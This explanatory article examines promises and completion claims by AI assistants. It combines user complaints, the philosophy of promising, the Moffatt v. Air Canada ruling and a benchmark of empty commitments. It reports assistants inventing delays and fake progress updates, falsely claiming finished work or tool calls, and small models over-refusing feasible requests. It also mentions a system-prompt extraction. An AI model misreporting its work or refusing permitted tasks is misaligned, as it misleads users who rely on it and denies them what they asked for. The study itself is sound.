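# Honest promises by AI assistants: deadlines, deliverables and outcomes

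## What kinds of assurance do AI assistants give?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer requests in ordinary language and increasingly carry out work, such as changing software, filling in spreadsheets and sending messages. As they work, they tell people that a file is finished, that a fix will last or that a summary will arrive in the morning. These are assurances, statements that invite the user to count on something.

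### The checkout example

On a Thursday at 10:00, a user tells an assistant that a shop's checkout page charges some customers twice. The user asks for a fix, and for a written report by 9:00 on Friday. The assistant answers, "Done. The fix will work, and I'll send the report by 9."

"Done" is a completion report, a statement that work has been done. The written report is still to come, so "Done" can only refer to the fix. It is false if the assistant has not changed the code that takes payments. It is also false, or nearly so, if the assistant changed a copy of the code that the live shop does not use, since anyone reading "Done" will assume that customers are now safe. Whether the statement is true does not depend on what happens on Friday, and it can be checked immediately against a log of what the assistant did.

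"The fix will work" is a prediction, so it can be right or wrong, but nobody can keep or break it. It is wrong if the page still charges customers twice, and finding that out sometimes takes longer than one would expect. Suppose the fault affects one order in 200 and the shop takes 50 orders overnight. Even if the fix does nothing, the chance of a night without a double charge is 0.995 to the power of 50, or about 78%, so such a night is only weak evidence that the fix worked.

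A single prediction is little evidence of whether an assistant's confidence deserves trust, because luck can make a careless assistant right or a careful one wrong. Researchers look at calibration, which is how well stated confidence matches results. If an assistant is well calibrated, about 80% of the fixes it calls 80% likely to work will work. Most people would take "will work" to mean something close to certainty, even without a percentage, so an assistant that says it of every fix is well calibrated only if nearly every fix works.

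"I'll send the report by 9" is a promise. It assures the hearer that the speaker will do something and gives the hearer a claim to have it done. The assistant breaks it if 9:00 on Friday passes without a report and the user has not agreed to a later time. A promise can also fail well before its deadline. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) start from the philosopher John Searle's point that a promise presupposes a speaker who can perform the act. If nothing in the assistant's software can make it act on Friday morning, the promise has already failed at 10:00 on Thursday. They call this an empty commitment. The user cannot detect it from the wording, which would be the same if the assistant could act.

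The grammar of an assurance doesn't reliably show which kind it is. "The report will be ready by 9" looks like a prediction, but a user who has just asked for the report will probably hear a promise. Tang and colleagues had to make such distinctions to count commitments. They exclude statements of ability ("I can set reminders") and narration such as "let me check that" when the check follows at once. They separately count offers ("want me to draft it?") and promises that depend on the user's next message ("once you send the file, I'll review it"), because the assistant does run again when the user writes.

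### Turns, tools and runtimes

Whether the report can arrive on Friday depends on software that most users never see. The central part is a language model, which takes in text and produces more text. It cannot open a file or send an email on its own, so it needs tools, which are functions such as "search these files" or "run this command". The model requests a tool by writing a short piece of text in a fixed format, known as a tool call. A surrounding program, called the runtime, reads the request, carries it out and passes back the result. The runtime also controls when the model runs and which tools and memory it has. An agent is a model that works through many steps with tools in this way.

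*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps that Codex, OpenAI's agent for software work, follows. In the checkout case, they would go roughly as follows. The runtime puts the user's message into a prompt with instructions and a list of tools, and sends it to the model. The model requests a search for the payment code. The runtime runs the search, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The model requests an edit, then a test run, and so on, possibly through hundreds of calls. The loop stops when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call, such as Bolin's example, "I added the architecture.md you asked for". Control then returns to the user. Everything from the user's message to that point is one turn.

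Every completed turn in Codex ends with a message to the user, very often a report that the task is done. The model generates this message the same way it generates a tool call, and no step in the loop, as Bolin describes it, compares the message with the tool calls that came before.

The model stops once its message is sent. When the user writes again, Codex sends the earlier conversation along with the new message, and the model reads it all from the start. The collaboration is a series of separate runs over a growing text, though it feels continuous to the user. A plain chatbot's runtime starts the model only when a user writes, so no computer is working on the user's request between messages.

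To work between messages, an assistant needs a runtime that starts the model again, at a set time or when some event occurs, or one that keeps a long turn going while the user is away. Asynchronous tool calling does not remove this need. OpenAI's *Async tool calling* describes a feature that lets a model carry on while a slow tool runs, but the developer's application still has to execute the tool. The model may have no information about any of this, because, as Tang and colleagues observe, developers give it a list of tools but almost never specify whether it will run again.

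### Users who waited

ChatGPT users have described waiting hours, days or weeks for work that was never under way. TechRadar's *I can’t actually keep working on a long, manual task like this* is an account by the site's AI editor, who uploaded nine photographs of printed tables, about 250 entries on early British jiu-jitsu black belts, and asked for a spreadsheet. ChatGPT recommended that he let it do the transcription and told him that its next message would contain a download link. After an hour he asked how much longer it would take, and ChatGPT told him two to three hours. The next day he still had no spreadsheet. ChatGPT then conceded that it could not keep working after a turn ends, but added that his question about timing had "paused the build". This was also false, because the turn had ended before he asked and no work was under way.

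The user had asked only for a spreadsheet, and the chatbot introduced the delay. Most of the complaints on OpenAI's user forum follow the same pattern. In *Simulations and GPT lies about its capabilities and wastes weeks with promises*, a subscriber working on equations in fluid dynamics got an estimate of 10 to 20 days for a set of simulations. In *Complaint Regarding Misleading Information and Repeated Errors*, a user wanted a 3D model file and a published website. ChatGPT estimated "three days", then "tomorrow", then "an hour", before replying that it could not produce them. In *Chat GPT lies*, a user submitted a document of more than 100 pages for editing, and ChatGPT responded with a project plan that included deadlines it had set itself.

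During the wait, users often got completion reports too. The fluid dynamics user received progress updates and preliminary conclusions, then a claim that the tables and charts were complete, then more than a week of supposed double-checking. The admission came after nearly a month. In *ChatGPT claims it can create a fusion 360 file*, a user describes about two days of hourly progress reports on a technical drawing, including trouble exporting a 150MB file, though ChatGPT had never started the drawing. PC Gamer's *I have been fooled* covers a Reddit user who spent 16 days on an illustrated children's book and then asked other people how to download the 700 pages, which did not exist. The reporter tried something similar with *Moby-Dick* and got one sample page with placeholders for the pictures, followed by questions about preferences and a claim that the PDF tools were "temporarily unavailable".

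Some of this evidence is less reliable than it looks. One person in the simulations thread posted a dated list of missed deadlines for website text from October 2024, but ChatGPT had compiled the list on request, so the dates are only as reliable as its other output.

Users mostly lose time, and the people most affected are those who rely on the assistant to keep track of things. In *ChatGPT promises to come back but never does*, a thread started by a programmer named Andrew, a contributor with memory problems describes realising weeks later that a promised piece of work had never come. Others in the thread found that a message like "How's it going?" got the task moving again. This makes sense because any message starts a new turn, but one user who tried it for two days got only more promises.

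Several of the people affected attribute chatbots' invented delays to eagerness to please. The technical term is sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what pleases the user at the expense of accuracy. When a user asks for a report by 9, "I'll send the report by 9" is the agreeable answer, whether or not the assistant can do it. This explanation is still a guess. The TechRadar editor leans towards it but calls the cause unclear, and a participant in the simulations thread suspects instead that the model picked up the habit from training with tools that do make users wait, for up to a minute.

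Forum posts show that the problem exists but not how common it is, because people write when something has gone wrong and nobody counts the conversations in which nothing did. Nearly all the complaints concern ChatGPT, as expected on a forum that OpenAI runs, so this is not evidence that other assistants behaved better.

One published figure gives a rough ceiling on how often a single model falsely claims to be working in the background. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that automated monitors, which read the model's reasoning, found GPT-5.2 Thinking deceptive 1.6% of the time in a large sample of pre-release traffic. That category includes claims of background work when none was occurring, along with invented citations, false accounts of what tools returned and several other things. The rate of false claims of background work must therefore have been below 1.6%, unless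 the monitors missed many of them.

Tang and colleagues searched two large collections of public chat logs, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, for requests to do something later. No candidate survived their review, because people ask chatbots to produce text. This doesn't show that the problem is rare, since in most of the forum cases the chatbot promised later work without being asked. In the team's own tests, which did ask for later action, failures ranged from 4.4% of replies for a leading model to 45.9% for four small models that had no tools.

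### What current products can do between messages

Many of the complaints describe products that have since changed. By late 2026, the major assistants can all do some work while the user is away, but only under certain conditions, several of which matter for a report due at 9:00.

ChatGPT has scheduled tasks, which run once, repeatedly or when something changes. Engadget's *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave them their own page in June 2026. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, eligible users on every plan can use them, but free users can choose only a loose window, such as the morning, and an exact time requires an eligible paid plan. A task may also pause for the user's approval before sending a message. The checkout report could be complete at 8:40 and still unsent at 9:00 because the user was asleep and had not yet approved it.

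Since July 2026 OpenAI has also offered ChatGPT Work, an agent that can "stay with a project for hours if needed", according to its *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). An earlier agent mode, in OpenAI's Atlas browser, tended to stop after a few minutes, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026). On the web and on phones, Work runs on remote computers, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* adds that coding tasks in Codex Cloud continue while the user's own machine sleeps. When the assistant says "I'll send the report by 9" in Work, a job may therefore be running to produce it. In the ordinary Chat mode, which is still available in the same app, nothing will carry out the promise unless the assistant has also created a scheduled task, which the user can look up in a list.

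Anthropic offers scheduled tasks for Claude on paid plans. They run remotely, even while the user's computer is asleep, but according to Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*, a task tied to a folder on the user's own computer runs only while that computer is awake and the app is open. Anthropic makes the same distinction in the desktop version of Claude Code, its programming agent. If the shop's code is on a laptop, closing the lid on Thursday evening could stop the report.

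Google's agent, Gemini Spark, runs schedules in the background for subscribers. It is not available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom or Nigeria, according to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*. Google states in *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* that start times are approximate and that a schedule does not run if the user has reached a usage limit or already has 15 tasks running. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork also has scheduled tasks. In Classmethod's *I tried setting up scheduled tasks in Copilot Cowork* (2026), a tester in Japan set one for 08:00 every day but saw the next run listed for 17:00. The nine-hour gap may have been specific to that setup.

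With features like these, an assistant can keep the promise in the checkout example if it schedules the later work before its Thursday turn ends. The work also has to start early enough for the report to be ready by 9:00, as the user asked.

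## Can an AI assistant make a promise, and who is bound by it?

An assistant that schedules the work on Thursday makes the 9:00 report possible, but whether anyone owes the user that report depends on what a promise is. Philosophers developed their accounts of promising with human speakers in mind, and most of those accounts require something an assistant may lack, such as intentions or authority over its own conduct.

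### Searle's conditions

The standard analysis of promising comes from Searle's *The structure of illocutionary acts* (1969), a chapter of *Speech Acts*. A speech act is something people do by speaking, such as ordering, apologising or promising. Searle gives nine conditions that are each necessary, and together sufficient, for a sincere promise without defects. *Is Searlean Insincere Promise a Speech Act?* (Ogleznev, 2019) lists them in full. Three of the conditions apply to nearly all speech and together require that the two parties can communicate in a shared language. The other six are specific to promising.

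"I'll send the report by 9" meets four of the six conditions fairly easily. It expresses a proposition, and the proposition is about a future act by the speaker. The user wants the report, because they asked for it. Searle also requires the speaker to believe this, and the request is at least in the text that the model works from. The fourth condition is that it must not be obvious to both sides that the act would happen anyway, and no report will arrive on Friday unless someone arranges it.

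The fifth condition is that the speaker intends to do the act. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can intend anything. An assistant that has scheduled a task for 8:00 on Friday has done more than one that has only said it will act then, but a scheduled task isn't obviously an intention either. Searle would not require the assistant to have the intention. He holds that people who promise without intending to perform have still promised, because they purport to have the intention, and he loosens the condition so that the speaker need only take responsibility for intending to act. Ogleznev rejects this and argues that there is no promise without the intention.

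The last condition, that the speaker must intend the words to create an obligation to do the act, is harder to avoid. A speaker with no intentions cannot meet it, and Searle's revision for insincere promises does not help. A human liar can meet it, because the liar deceives by taking on an obligation without meaning to honour it.

The idea of an empty commitment rests on the presupposition that speakers can do what they promise. This presupposition appears in a later work, Searle and Vanderveken's *Introduction to the theory of speech acts* (1985), and is not among the nine. It implies that nobody can consistently promise an act while denying that they can do it. Searle and Vanderveken distinguish speech acts that fail outright from those that succeed with a defect. For example, an ordinary person who announces "I hereby excommunicate you" fails to excommunicate anyone. A promise to do something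 the hearer doesn't want is still a promise, though a defective one. If inability is also only a defect, an assistant with no scheduler that promises a report for Friday has still promised it, and the user may have a claim against somebody.

### Why promises bind

Philosophers also disagree about why a promiser has to keep a promise, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) surveys the main explanations. These explanations lead to different answers about who, if anyone, owes the user a report.

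One explanation treats promising as a social practice with rules, like a game. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that a promise would make no sense to someone who had never lived in society. He thought people first keep their word because they see that everyone gains from it, and a moral feeling then reinforces the habit. The political philosopher John Rawls stated the central rule, which is that anyone who says "I promise to do X" in the appropriate circumstances is to do X, unless some excuse applies. The rule binds people who have voluntarily accepted the benefits of a fair practice, because breaking it would be free-riding on everyone else's reliability.

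Such a rule could cover software, since a chess program's move counts as a move whether or not the program meant it. But Rawls requires promises to be voluntary and deliberate, and he ties the duty to keep them to benefits received. It is hard to see what a model gains from being trusted, while the company that sells it gains customers, so the practice account suggests that the promise binds the company.

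What counts as a binding promise also varies between cultures. Ogleznev describes work by the linguist Inge Egner on some West African cultures, including Koma communities in rural Ghana, where "I will come to the ceremony" can be a polite promise that neither side treats as binding. Saying openly that one can't come would suggest not caring about the relationship. Assistants' promises could become similar courtesies if everyone learned to understand them that way, but the people who waited weeks for files from ChatGPT did not.

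A second explanation is that breaking a promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints. Scanlon (1998) contrasts this with the practice view in *Promising* and offers his own version, Principle F. It applies when a speaker deliberately leads a hearer to expect that the speaker will do something, knows that the hearer wants to be assured of it, aims to give that assurance, and has good reason to believe they have given it. Both must also know this about each other. The speaker must then do what they led the hearer to expect, unless the hearer agrees otherwise or some special justification applies.

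Read strictly, Principle F binds nobody in the checkout case. The user largely meets the conditions that apply to them, since they want the assurance and now expect a report. But the conditions for the speaker are almost all about aims and knowledge, and the assistant may have neither. The company has both in a general way, although no employee knows that this user expects this report.

Critics have raised two objections to expectation accounts that matter for assistants. The first is that these accounts are circular, because the hearer's reason to trust the speaker is that the promise binds, yet the promise is supposed to bind because the hearer trusts the speaker. An assistant might escape this objection, since a user can trust it on its record, as people trust a train timetable. The second is the case of the profligate friend, who has broken so many promises that nobody believes a new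 one. If only expectations matter, he has no obligation to keep the new promise, and an assistant notorious for empty commitments would likewise be less obligated the less reliable it became. This strange result suggests that expectations can't be the only source of the obligation.

The third explanation is that a promise hands over authority. Owens (2006), in *A simple theory of promising*, argues that someone who promises you a lift home gives you the right to decide whether they must drive you. You can insist on the lift or let them off, for good or bad reasons. A prediction doesn't give you that right. Owens imagines a man who is fairly sure he will join a demonstration. He tells the organiser that it would be reasonable to save him a seat on the coach, but that he hasn't decided whether to go. If the morning papers change his mind, he must warn the organiser, but he has no duty to go.

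A speaker can hand over only authority that it has. An assistant has little, because the company controls when it runs, which tools it has and whether it is switched off overnight. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz grounds promising in the value of being able to bind oneself to others. He describes such powers as belonging to "people (or institutions)", though he adds that the value of an institution's power needs a somewhat different explanation. On this account a company can promise, but it is less clear that it does so through a sentence that none of its staff chose or read.

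### Singh's account of commitments

Computer scientists had a practical reason to avoid questions about minds, because they wanted programs built by different people to deal with one another, and one program cannot inspect another's beliefs. *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) defines a commitment as a relation with four parts, written C(x, y, G, p). Here x is the debtor, y is the creditor, G is the context group, whose norms apply and which settles disputes, and p is the condition that must come true. In the checkout case, y is the user and p is that the user has the report by 9:00 on Friday. G could be the service's terms of use together with consumer law, but who x is remains an open question.

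Singh lists six things that can happen to a commitment.

| Operation | Who performs it | In the checkout case |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Usually the debtor | "I'll send the report by 9" |
| Discharge | The debtor, by making p true | The report arrives at 8:40 |
| Cancel | The debtor, within the group's rules | "I can't do this after all" |
| Release | The creditor or the group | "Don't bother, I've found the cause" |
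| Delegate | The new debtor or the group | A human engineer takes over the report |
| Assign | The creditor, if authorised, or the group | The shop's manager becomes the person who can demand it |

AI models do not always respect limits on who may release them from a promise. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), larger models dropped promises when anyone directly told them they could.

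A later form of the 1999 definition adds a separate condition, so that the debtor commits to bring about a result if that condition holds. *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* credits this form to a 2008 paper by Singh. "Once you send the log file, I'll write the report" is conditional until the file arrives. The debtor then owes the report unconditionally, and the commitment is eventually satisfied or violated unless someone cancels or releases it first. Tang and colleagues build on this tradition and add a time window, which any promise with a deadline needs.

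Singh's later essay *Commitments in multiagent systems* also distinguishes practical commitments, to bring something about, from dialectical ones, which claim that something is true. "I'll send the report by 9" creates a practical commitment. "Done" and "The fix will work" create dialectical ones. All three statements can therefore leave a debtor answerable to the user, although only the first is a promise.

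Singh requires people to judge commitments by the state of the world, not by what any agent believes, unless the commitment is itself about beliefs. For example, he treats "making the sky green" and "making the sky appear green to the creditor" as different commitments. An assistant that commits to repairing the checkout page does not meet that commitment by convincing the user that the page works.

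A debtor can have commitments in this sense without any beliefs or intentions, so Searle's hardest condition no longer applies. But the formalism itself gives no reason why a debtor ought to perform, and relies on the group G to supply one. In Singh's example of a sale on eBay, the marketplace might penalise a seller who fails to ship the goods. If no group will do anything about a missed report, the commitment still exists formally, but the user gets little from it.

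### Who is the debtor?

The model is a poor candidate to be bound by the promise. It serves many users at once and has no money to compensate them, and the company may replace it at any time. If the user writes at 9:05 on Friday to ask where the report is, the message may go to a newer model than the one that produced the promise.

Whether an AI assistant can keep a promise depends on the deployed service, meaning the model together with its runtime and tools. But the service is only software, so a user cannot sue it, and fining it would achieve nothing.

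The company will still exist on Friday, decides what the service can do, and can pay. Singh's framework can accommodate a company, since a corporation can act as a single party towards outsiders while consisting of many agents. The difficulty is explaining how the assistant's words bind the company. Searle and Vanderveken hold that a speaker cannot promise that someone else will do something, only that the speaker will see to it that they do. Tang and colleagues cite the matching result for software: one agent cannot directly commit another. They therefore count "A colleague will call you back" as empty when the assistant has no means of passing on the request.

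If the assistant and the company are separate agents, the assistant can bind the company only if the company has given it a role in which it can make promises on the company's behalf. If the assistant is simply one of the ways the company addresses its customers, the company itself is making the promise.

The user can also be the one bound by a promise. Tang and colleagues treat text that an agent drafts on someone's behalf as making no commitment for the agent itself. If a shop owner has an assistant email customers that refunds will arrive by Monday, the customers will expect the shop to keep that promise.

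### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, had to decide whether a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline would not consider requests after travel.

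Moffatt bought a flight from Vancouver to Toronto for 794.98 Canadian dollars and a return flight for 845.38. Moffatt applied for the reduction on 17 November and spent months asking for it. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still did not pay the refund.

The tribunal treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it had negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable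 submission". In his view the chatbot was part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, which came to $812.02 with interest and fees.

The tribunal held Air Canada liable for the chatbot's false statement about the airline's policy, without asking whether the chatbot had made a promise or what sort of program it was. But the damages equalled the discount that, on the tribunal's figures, Moffatt would have received if the statement had been true, so Air Canada owed about as much as if it had been held to a promise.

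Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on liability for pre-programmed tools. In a message to a legal mailing list, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so the tribunal did not decide whether a company can use the obvious defence that its terms disclaim its chatbot's statements.

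In the checkout case, the reasoning fits "Done" best, because it is a statement of fact, the user would reasonably rely on it, and every further double charge could cost the shop money. "I'll send the report by 9" fits less well because it is about the future. The user could argue that it also implied a false claim about the present, that the service was able to send a report on Friday. Even then, the user would have to prove a loss, which would be difficult for the people on OpenAI's forum who waited for weeks but lost no identifiable sum.

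### The case that assistants cannot promise

Some would say that the assistant has promised nothing and that the user is mistaken to think it has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example of a person who says "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" while asleep, and so uses the right words without making a promise. A sceptic can argue that a language model likewise produces the sentence without committing to anything.

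*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) argues against the more radical sceptical view that a model's words mean nothing. It leaves aside whether AI is conscious and argues that facts outside a system, such as its causal history, can explain what its outputs mean. On this view, "by 9" can mean nine o'clock whatever is happening inside the model. But words can be meaningful without making a promise, as the sleeper's are.

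Owens's account supports the sceptic. He argues that nobody can promise inadvertently, because only people who mean to take on a promissory obligation acquire one. The legal scholar Patrick Atiyah disagreed, holding that a promise is valid whenever someone behaves in a way that others can reasonably take as showing an intention to be bound. Owens answers with the example of a bridegroom who believes he is at a rehearsal, with an old flame standing in for his fiancée, when the ceremony is real. He appears to intend to be bound, but surely he may still marry his fiancée.

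The example is persuasive about the bridegroom but much less so about a company. Owens himself finds the conclusion clearest where there has been no negligence. A business that offers an assistant to millions of people, and has read their complaints about promised files that never came, should know how they take the assistant's words. Atiyah's test seems fairer for such a business, even if the assistant itself promises nothing.

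Users also have a claim even if they lose this argument. Owens accepts that people who merely make statements take on duties, whether they mean to or not. They must be sincere, have reasonable grounds, and warn those relying on them if the statement turns out to be wrong. A speaker who makes wild assertions to a sceptical audience can still wrong a more trusting person who overhears. If assistants' promises are only statements about the future, the company behind them plausibly has these duties. An empty commitment would then breach at least the duty to have reasonable grounds, because nobody had any.

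According to Owens, saying "I'm not promising" is enough to prevent a promise, but a speaker can escape the duties that come with a statement only by weakening or withdrawing it. To remove those duties, a warning at the bottom of the screen that AI makes mistakes would have to change what the user takes from "I'll send the report by 9", and that sentence expresses no doubt.

A duty to warn and a promise still give the user different things. If the user needs the report for a meeting at 9:15, a message at 8:00 that it will be late could satisfy a duty to warn, but a promise would be outstanding until the report arrived or the user agreed to go without it.

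## What happens when an assistant promises something it has no means to do?

Friday's report can reach the user by 9:00 only if the service has some way to write and deliver it by then, regardless of who owes it. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang and colleagues give a test for this that anyone who knows how an assistant is set up can apply on Thursday. They also measure how often models make promises that fail the test.

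### Testing whether a promise is possible

Tang and colleagues write a commitment as ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩. This means x owes y the action α within the time window δ once the condition φ holds, unless ρ releases x. In the checkout case, α is sending the report and δ ends at 9:00 on Friday. The promise has no condition, so φ holds from the start.

One test compares the promise with the assistant's affordances, which are its tools plus four facts about the runtime: whether the assistant can act after the turn ends, whether it can schedule actions or respond to outside events, whether it remembers earlier conversations, and whether it can get other people to act. The promise is possible if some sequence of steps available to the assistant would perform the promised action within the time limit once the promise's condition is met. Otherwise it is empty. A promise that the assistant could keep but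 later forgets would still pass this test.

An empty commitment is a capability failure if the assistant has no tool for the promised act. It is a temporal failure if the act is due when the assistant isn't running and can't be started. It is an agentive failure if someone else has to act and the assistant has no power to commit them. One promise can fail in several of these ways.

Even when an assistant is able to keep a promise, it still has to arrange to do so. The promise is anchored if the assistant calls the necessary tool in the same turn, and unanchored if it doesn't. If the assistant instead says it has already made the arrangement, but no tool call did so, that is a false action claim. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use business software, has a similar category called "action hallucination".

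| What the assistant says on Thursday | What the service has | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll send the report by 9" | No scheduler | Empty (temporal failure) |
| "I'll email you the report by 9" | A scheduler but no email tool | Empty (capability failure) |
| "One of our engineers will send it by 9" | No way to pass on the request | Empty (agentive failure) |
| "I'll send the report by 9" | A scheduler, which the assistant calls | Anchored |
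| "I'll send the report by 9" | A scheduler, which the assistant does not call | Unanchored |
| "I've scheduled the report for 9" | A scheduler, which the assistant does not call | False action claim |

ChatGPT's scheduler is a tool of this kind. In *ChatGPT reveals the system prompt for ChatGPT Tasks*, Willison (2025) describes getting the chatbot to print its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation, and finding the scheduler specified there. But having the tool isn't always enough to keep a promise. According to OpenAI, a task created in a ChatGPT project cannot read files uploaded to that project. If the checkout report depended on payment logs uploaded there, the task could run on time but have no data to report. A Plus subscriber with five active tasks must also pause or delete one, or wait for one to finish, before adding another.

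Scheduled tasks do not work in ChatGPT's voice chats. In Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT makes this glaring mistake with total confidence*, a writer describes asking voice mode for a 10-minute timer while baking. ChatGPT replied that it had started one and would let her know when the time was up. Half an hour later she had heard nothing. Saying it had started the timer was a false action claim, and saying it would alert her was an empty commitment. Tang and colleagues would count the reply only as a false action claim, because their rules give that label priority.

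OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the timer problem "a known issue" and said a fix might take another year, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI acknowledges ChatGPT voice model cannot track time* (2026). Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says It’ll Take Another Year* reports that when a user played Altman's remarks to the chatbot, it insisted that it could keep time, then gave 7 minutes and 42 seconds for a mile run that the user claimed to have finished almost immediately. Checking how an assistant is set up is therefore more reliable than asking it whether it can do something.

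Tang and colleagues check for anchoring by looking only for a call to a suitable tool. They do not compare the call's details with the promise, so an assistant that promised a report by 9:00 but scheduled it for 19:00 would pass.

### How they tested the models

The benchmark has 293 requests for things that would normally happen after the current turn. Of these, 93 are for reminders and other follow-ups. There are 50 each of four other kinds: watching for an event, arranging for a person to call, delivering something later, and remembering a fact for the next conversation. The checkout report is most like the requests to deliver something later, such as "Send me a summary of this thread tomorrow morning."

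The researchers gave every request to each model in five setups. In one, the assistant had no tools. In another, it had a clock, a calculator and a document search, none of which let it act after the turn. Each of the other three added either a scheduler, a memory or a way to send tickets to human staff, so that the researchers could see the effect of each separately. No setup let the assistant send emails, text messages or files, or make phone calls, and all the tools were simulated.

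The team tested each setup with and without a short statement of the runtime facts, and with the model playing either a general assistant or a support agent for a fictional energy company. That made 20 conditions. Four small open-weight models, which anyone can download, produced 23,440 replies across them. These were Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 14B. The team ran GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, separately in the same conditions.

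An automatic checker labelled the replies. One language model extracted each promise of later action without seeing the setup, so that the assistant's abilities would not affect what counted as a promise. Fixed rules then decided in nearly all cases whether the promise was possible and whether a tool call anchored it. A language model also answered five yes-or-no questions about the reply, including whether it contained a false action claim.

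The failure rate is the share of replies with a false claim, an empty commitment or an unanchored promise. If the request is impossible, a reply that says so counts as a good result, which Tang and colleagues call a deferral. Declining a request the assistant could have served is over-refusal, which they report separately because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by refusing everything.

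### How often the promises were empty

When the open models acted as general assistants with no tools and no information about the runtime, they failed in 45.9% of replies. Empty commitments made up 37.2% of all replies and false claims 8.7%. Qwen had the lowest failure rate, at 35.5%, and Ministral the highest, at 59.7%. Another 41.2% of replies were deferrals, so the models could recognise an impossible request, but not consistently.

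The failure rate varied widely by type of request. Across both roles, the models failed on 82% of requests to remember something, 47% of requests to deliver something later and 19% of requests to watch for an event. The headline figure therefore depends on the mix of requests in the benchmark. The team wrote 153 of the 293 requests from templates, including all the requests for later delivery and almost all the memory requests. Replies to the template requests failed 51.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% for requests adapted from voice-assistant commands and 12.0% for those from customer support.

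The checker also raises false alarms. Two people labelled 300 replies, including 100 that both labelled, and agreed almost completely on those 100. The checker caught 92% of the failures they found, but only 69% of the replies it flagged were ones they judged to be failures. It typically mistook a deferral or a clarifying question for an empty commitment. Counting all such disagreements as non-failures lowers the 45.9% to 31.5% and the best open model's rate to 24.3%. Tang and colleagues treat these as lower bounds because they exclude failures that the checker missed. However, the bounds are based on a few hundred labels spread over all the setups, so the true rate could be somewhat lower.

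Even the lower figure is a rate among requests for later action, which used to be rare. The team sampled about 49,000 replies in the WildChat logs from 2023–24 assistants without tools. They ran the checker on the 6,569 replies whose wording resembled a promise or a claim of completed action, and on a random 1,994 of the rest. They estimated 2.7 empty commitments per 1,000 replies. When people reviewed 49 of the commitments the checker had flagged, they confirmed only seven as empty. Most of the others were promises inside stories or emails the user had asked for, or descriptions of what the same reply was about to do. Adjusting for this lowers the estimate to about 0.39 per 1,000. Tang and colleagues point out that the rate should matter more as people ask assistants to follow up on things more often.

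Adding a tool removed the failures it addressed and left most of the others. With a scheduler, temporal failures almost disappeared and the overall failure rate was 14.8%, but about a third of the promises still needed something the assistant lacked, such as email or memory. The failure rate was 23.7% with a ticketing tool and 28.8% with memory.

Models sometimes claimed to have made a tool call when they hadn't. In the memory setup, Llama saved something in 62.8% of replies and made false claims in 2.0%. The other three models saved something in fewer than 20% of replies and made false claims in 10.9% to 15.7%, typically that a preference "has been saved". But when it had no tools, Llama had failed in half its replies. Gemma and Qwen had declined more of the impossible requests, but once they had a scheduler, they also refused 9.3% and 15.0%, respectively, of the requests they could have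 fulfilled. The more careful models seem to have been cautious in general rather than able to tell which requests they could fulfill.

The open models failed less often (30.6%) when they acted as support agents with no tools, but 27.3% of their promises in that role were that somebody else would act, compared with 1.3% when they were general assistants. A company that deploys a support assistant would therefore do well to give it a working way to reach staff.

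### GPT-6.1 Sol

GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of replies and deferred in 81.6% when it had no tools and no information about the runtime. It made no false action claims in its 5,860 replies across all conditions.

GPT-6.1 Sol was also the language model inside the checker, so it judged its own replies. The human labels cover only the open models, so they can't be used to check those judgments. Still, the checker would have to have missed more than four in five of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures for its true failure rate to reach 24.3%, the lower bound for the best open model. GPT-6.1 Sol's advantage is therefore probably real. The cause is less clear, because GPT-6.1 Sol differs from the open models in size and training, and it ran with a little reasoning while they ran with none.

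When GPT-6.1 Sol had a scheduler, it backed 34.8% of replies with a tool call and never refused a task it could have done. Most of another 36.5% were questions, such as what time the user wanted a reminder. Of its relevant promises, 1.2% were unanchored, with a confidence interval from 0 to 4.0%. The open models' rate was 7.6%, though Gemma had none. Tang and colleagues write that promises without the necessary call "remain in every model", which is strong wording given that Gemma had none and GPT-6.1 Sol's interval includes zero.

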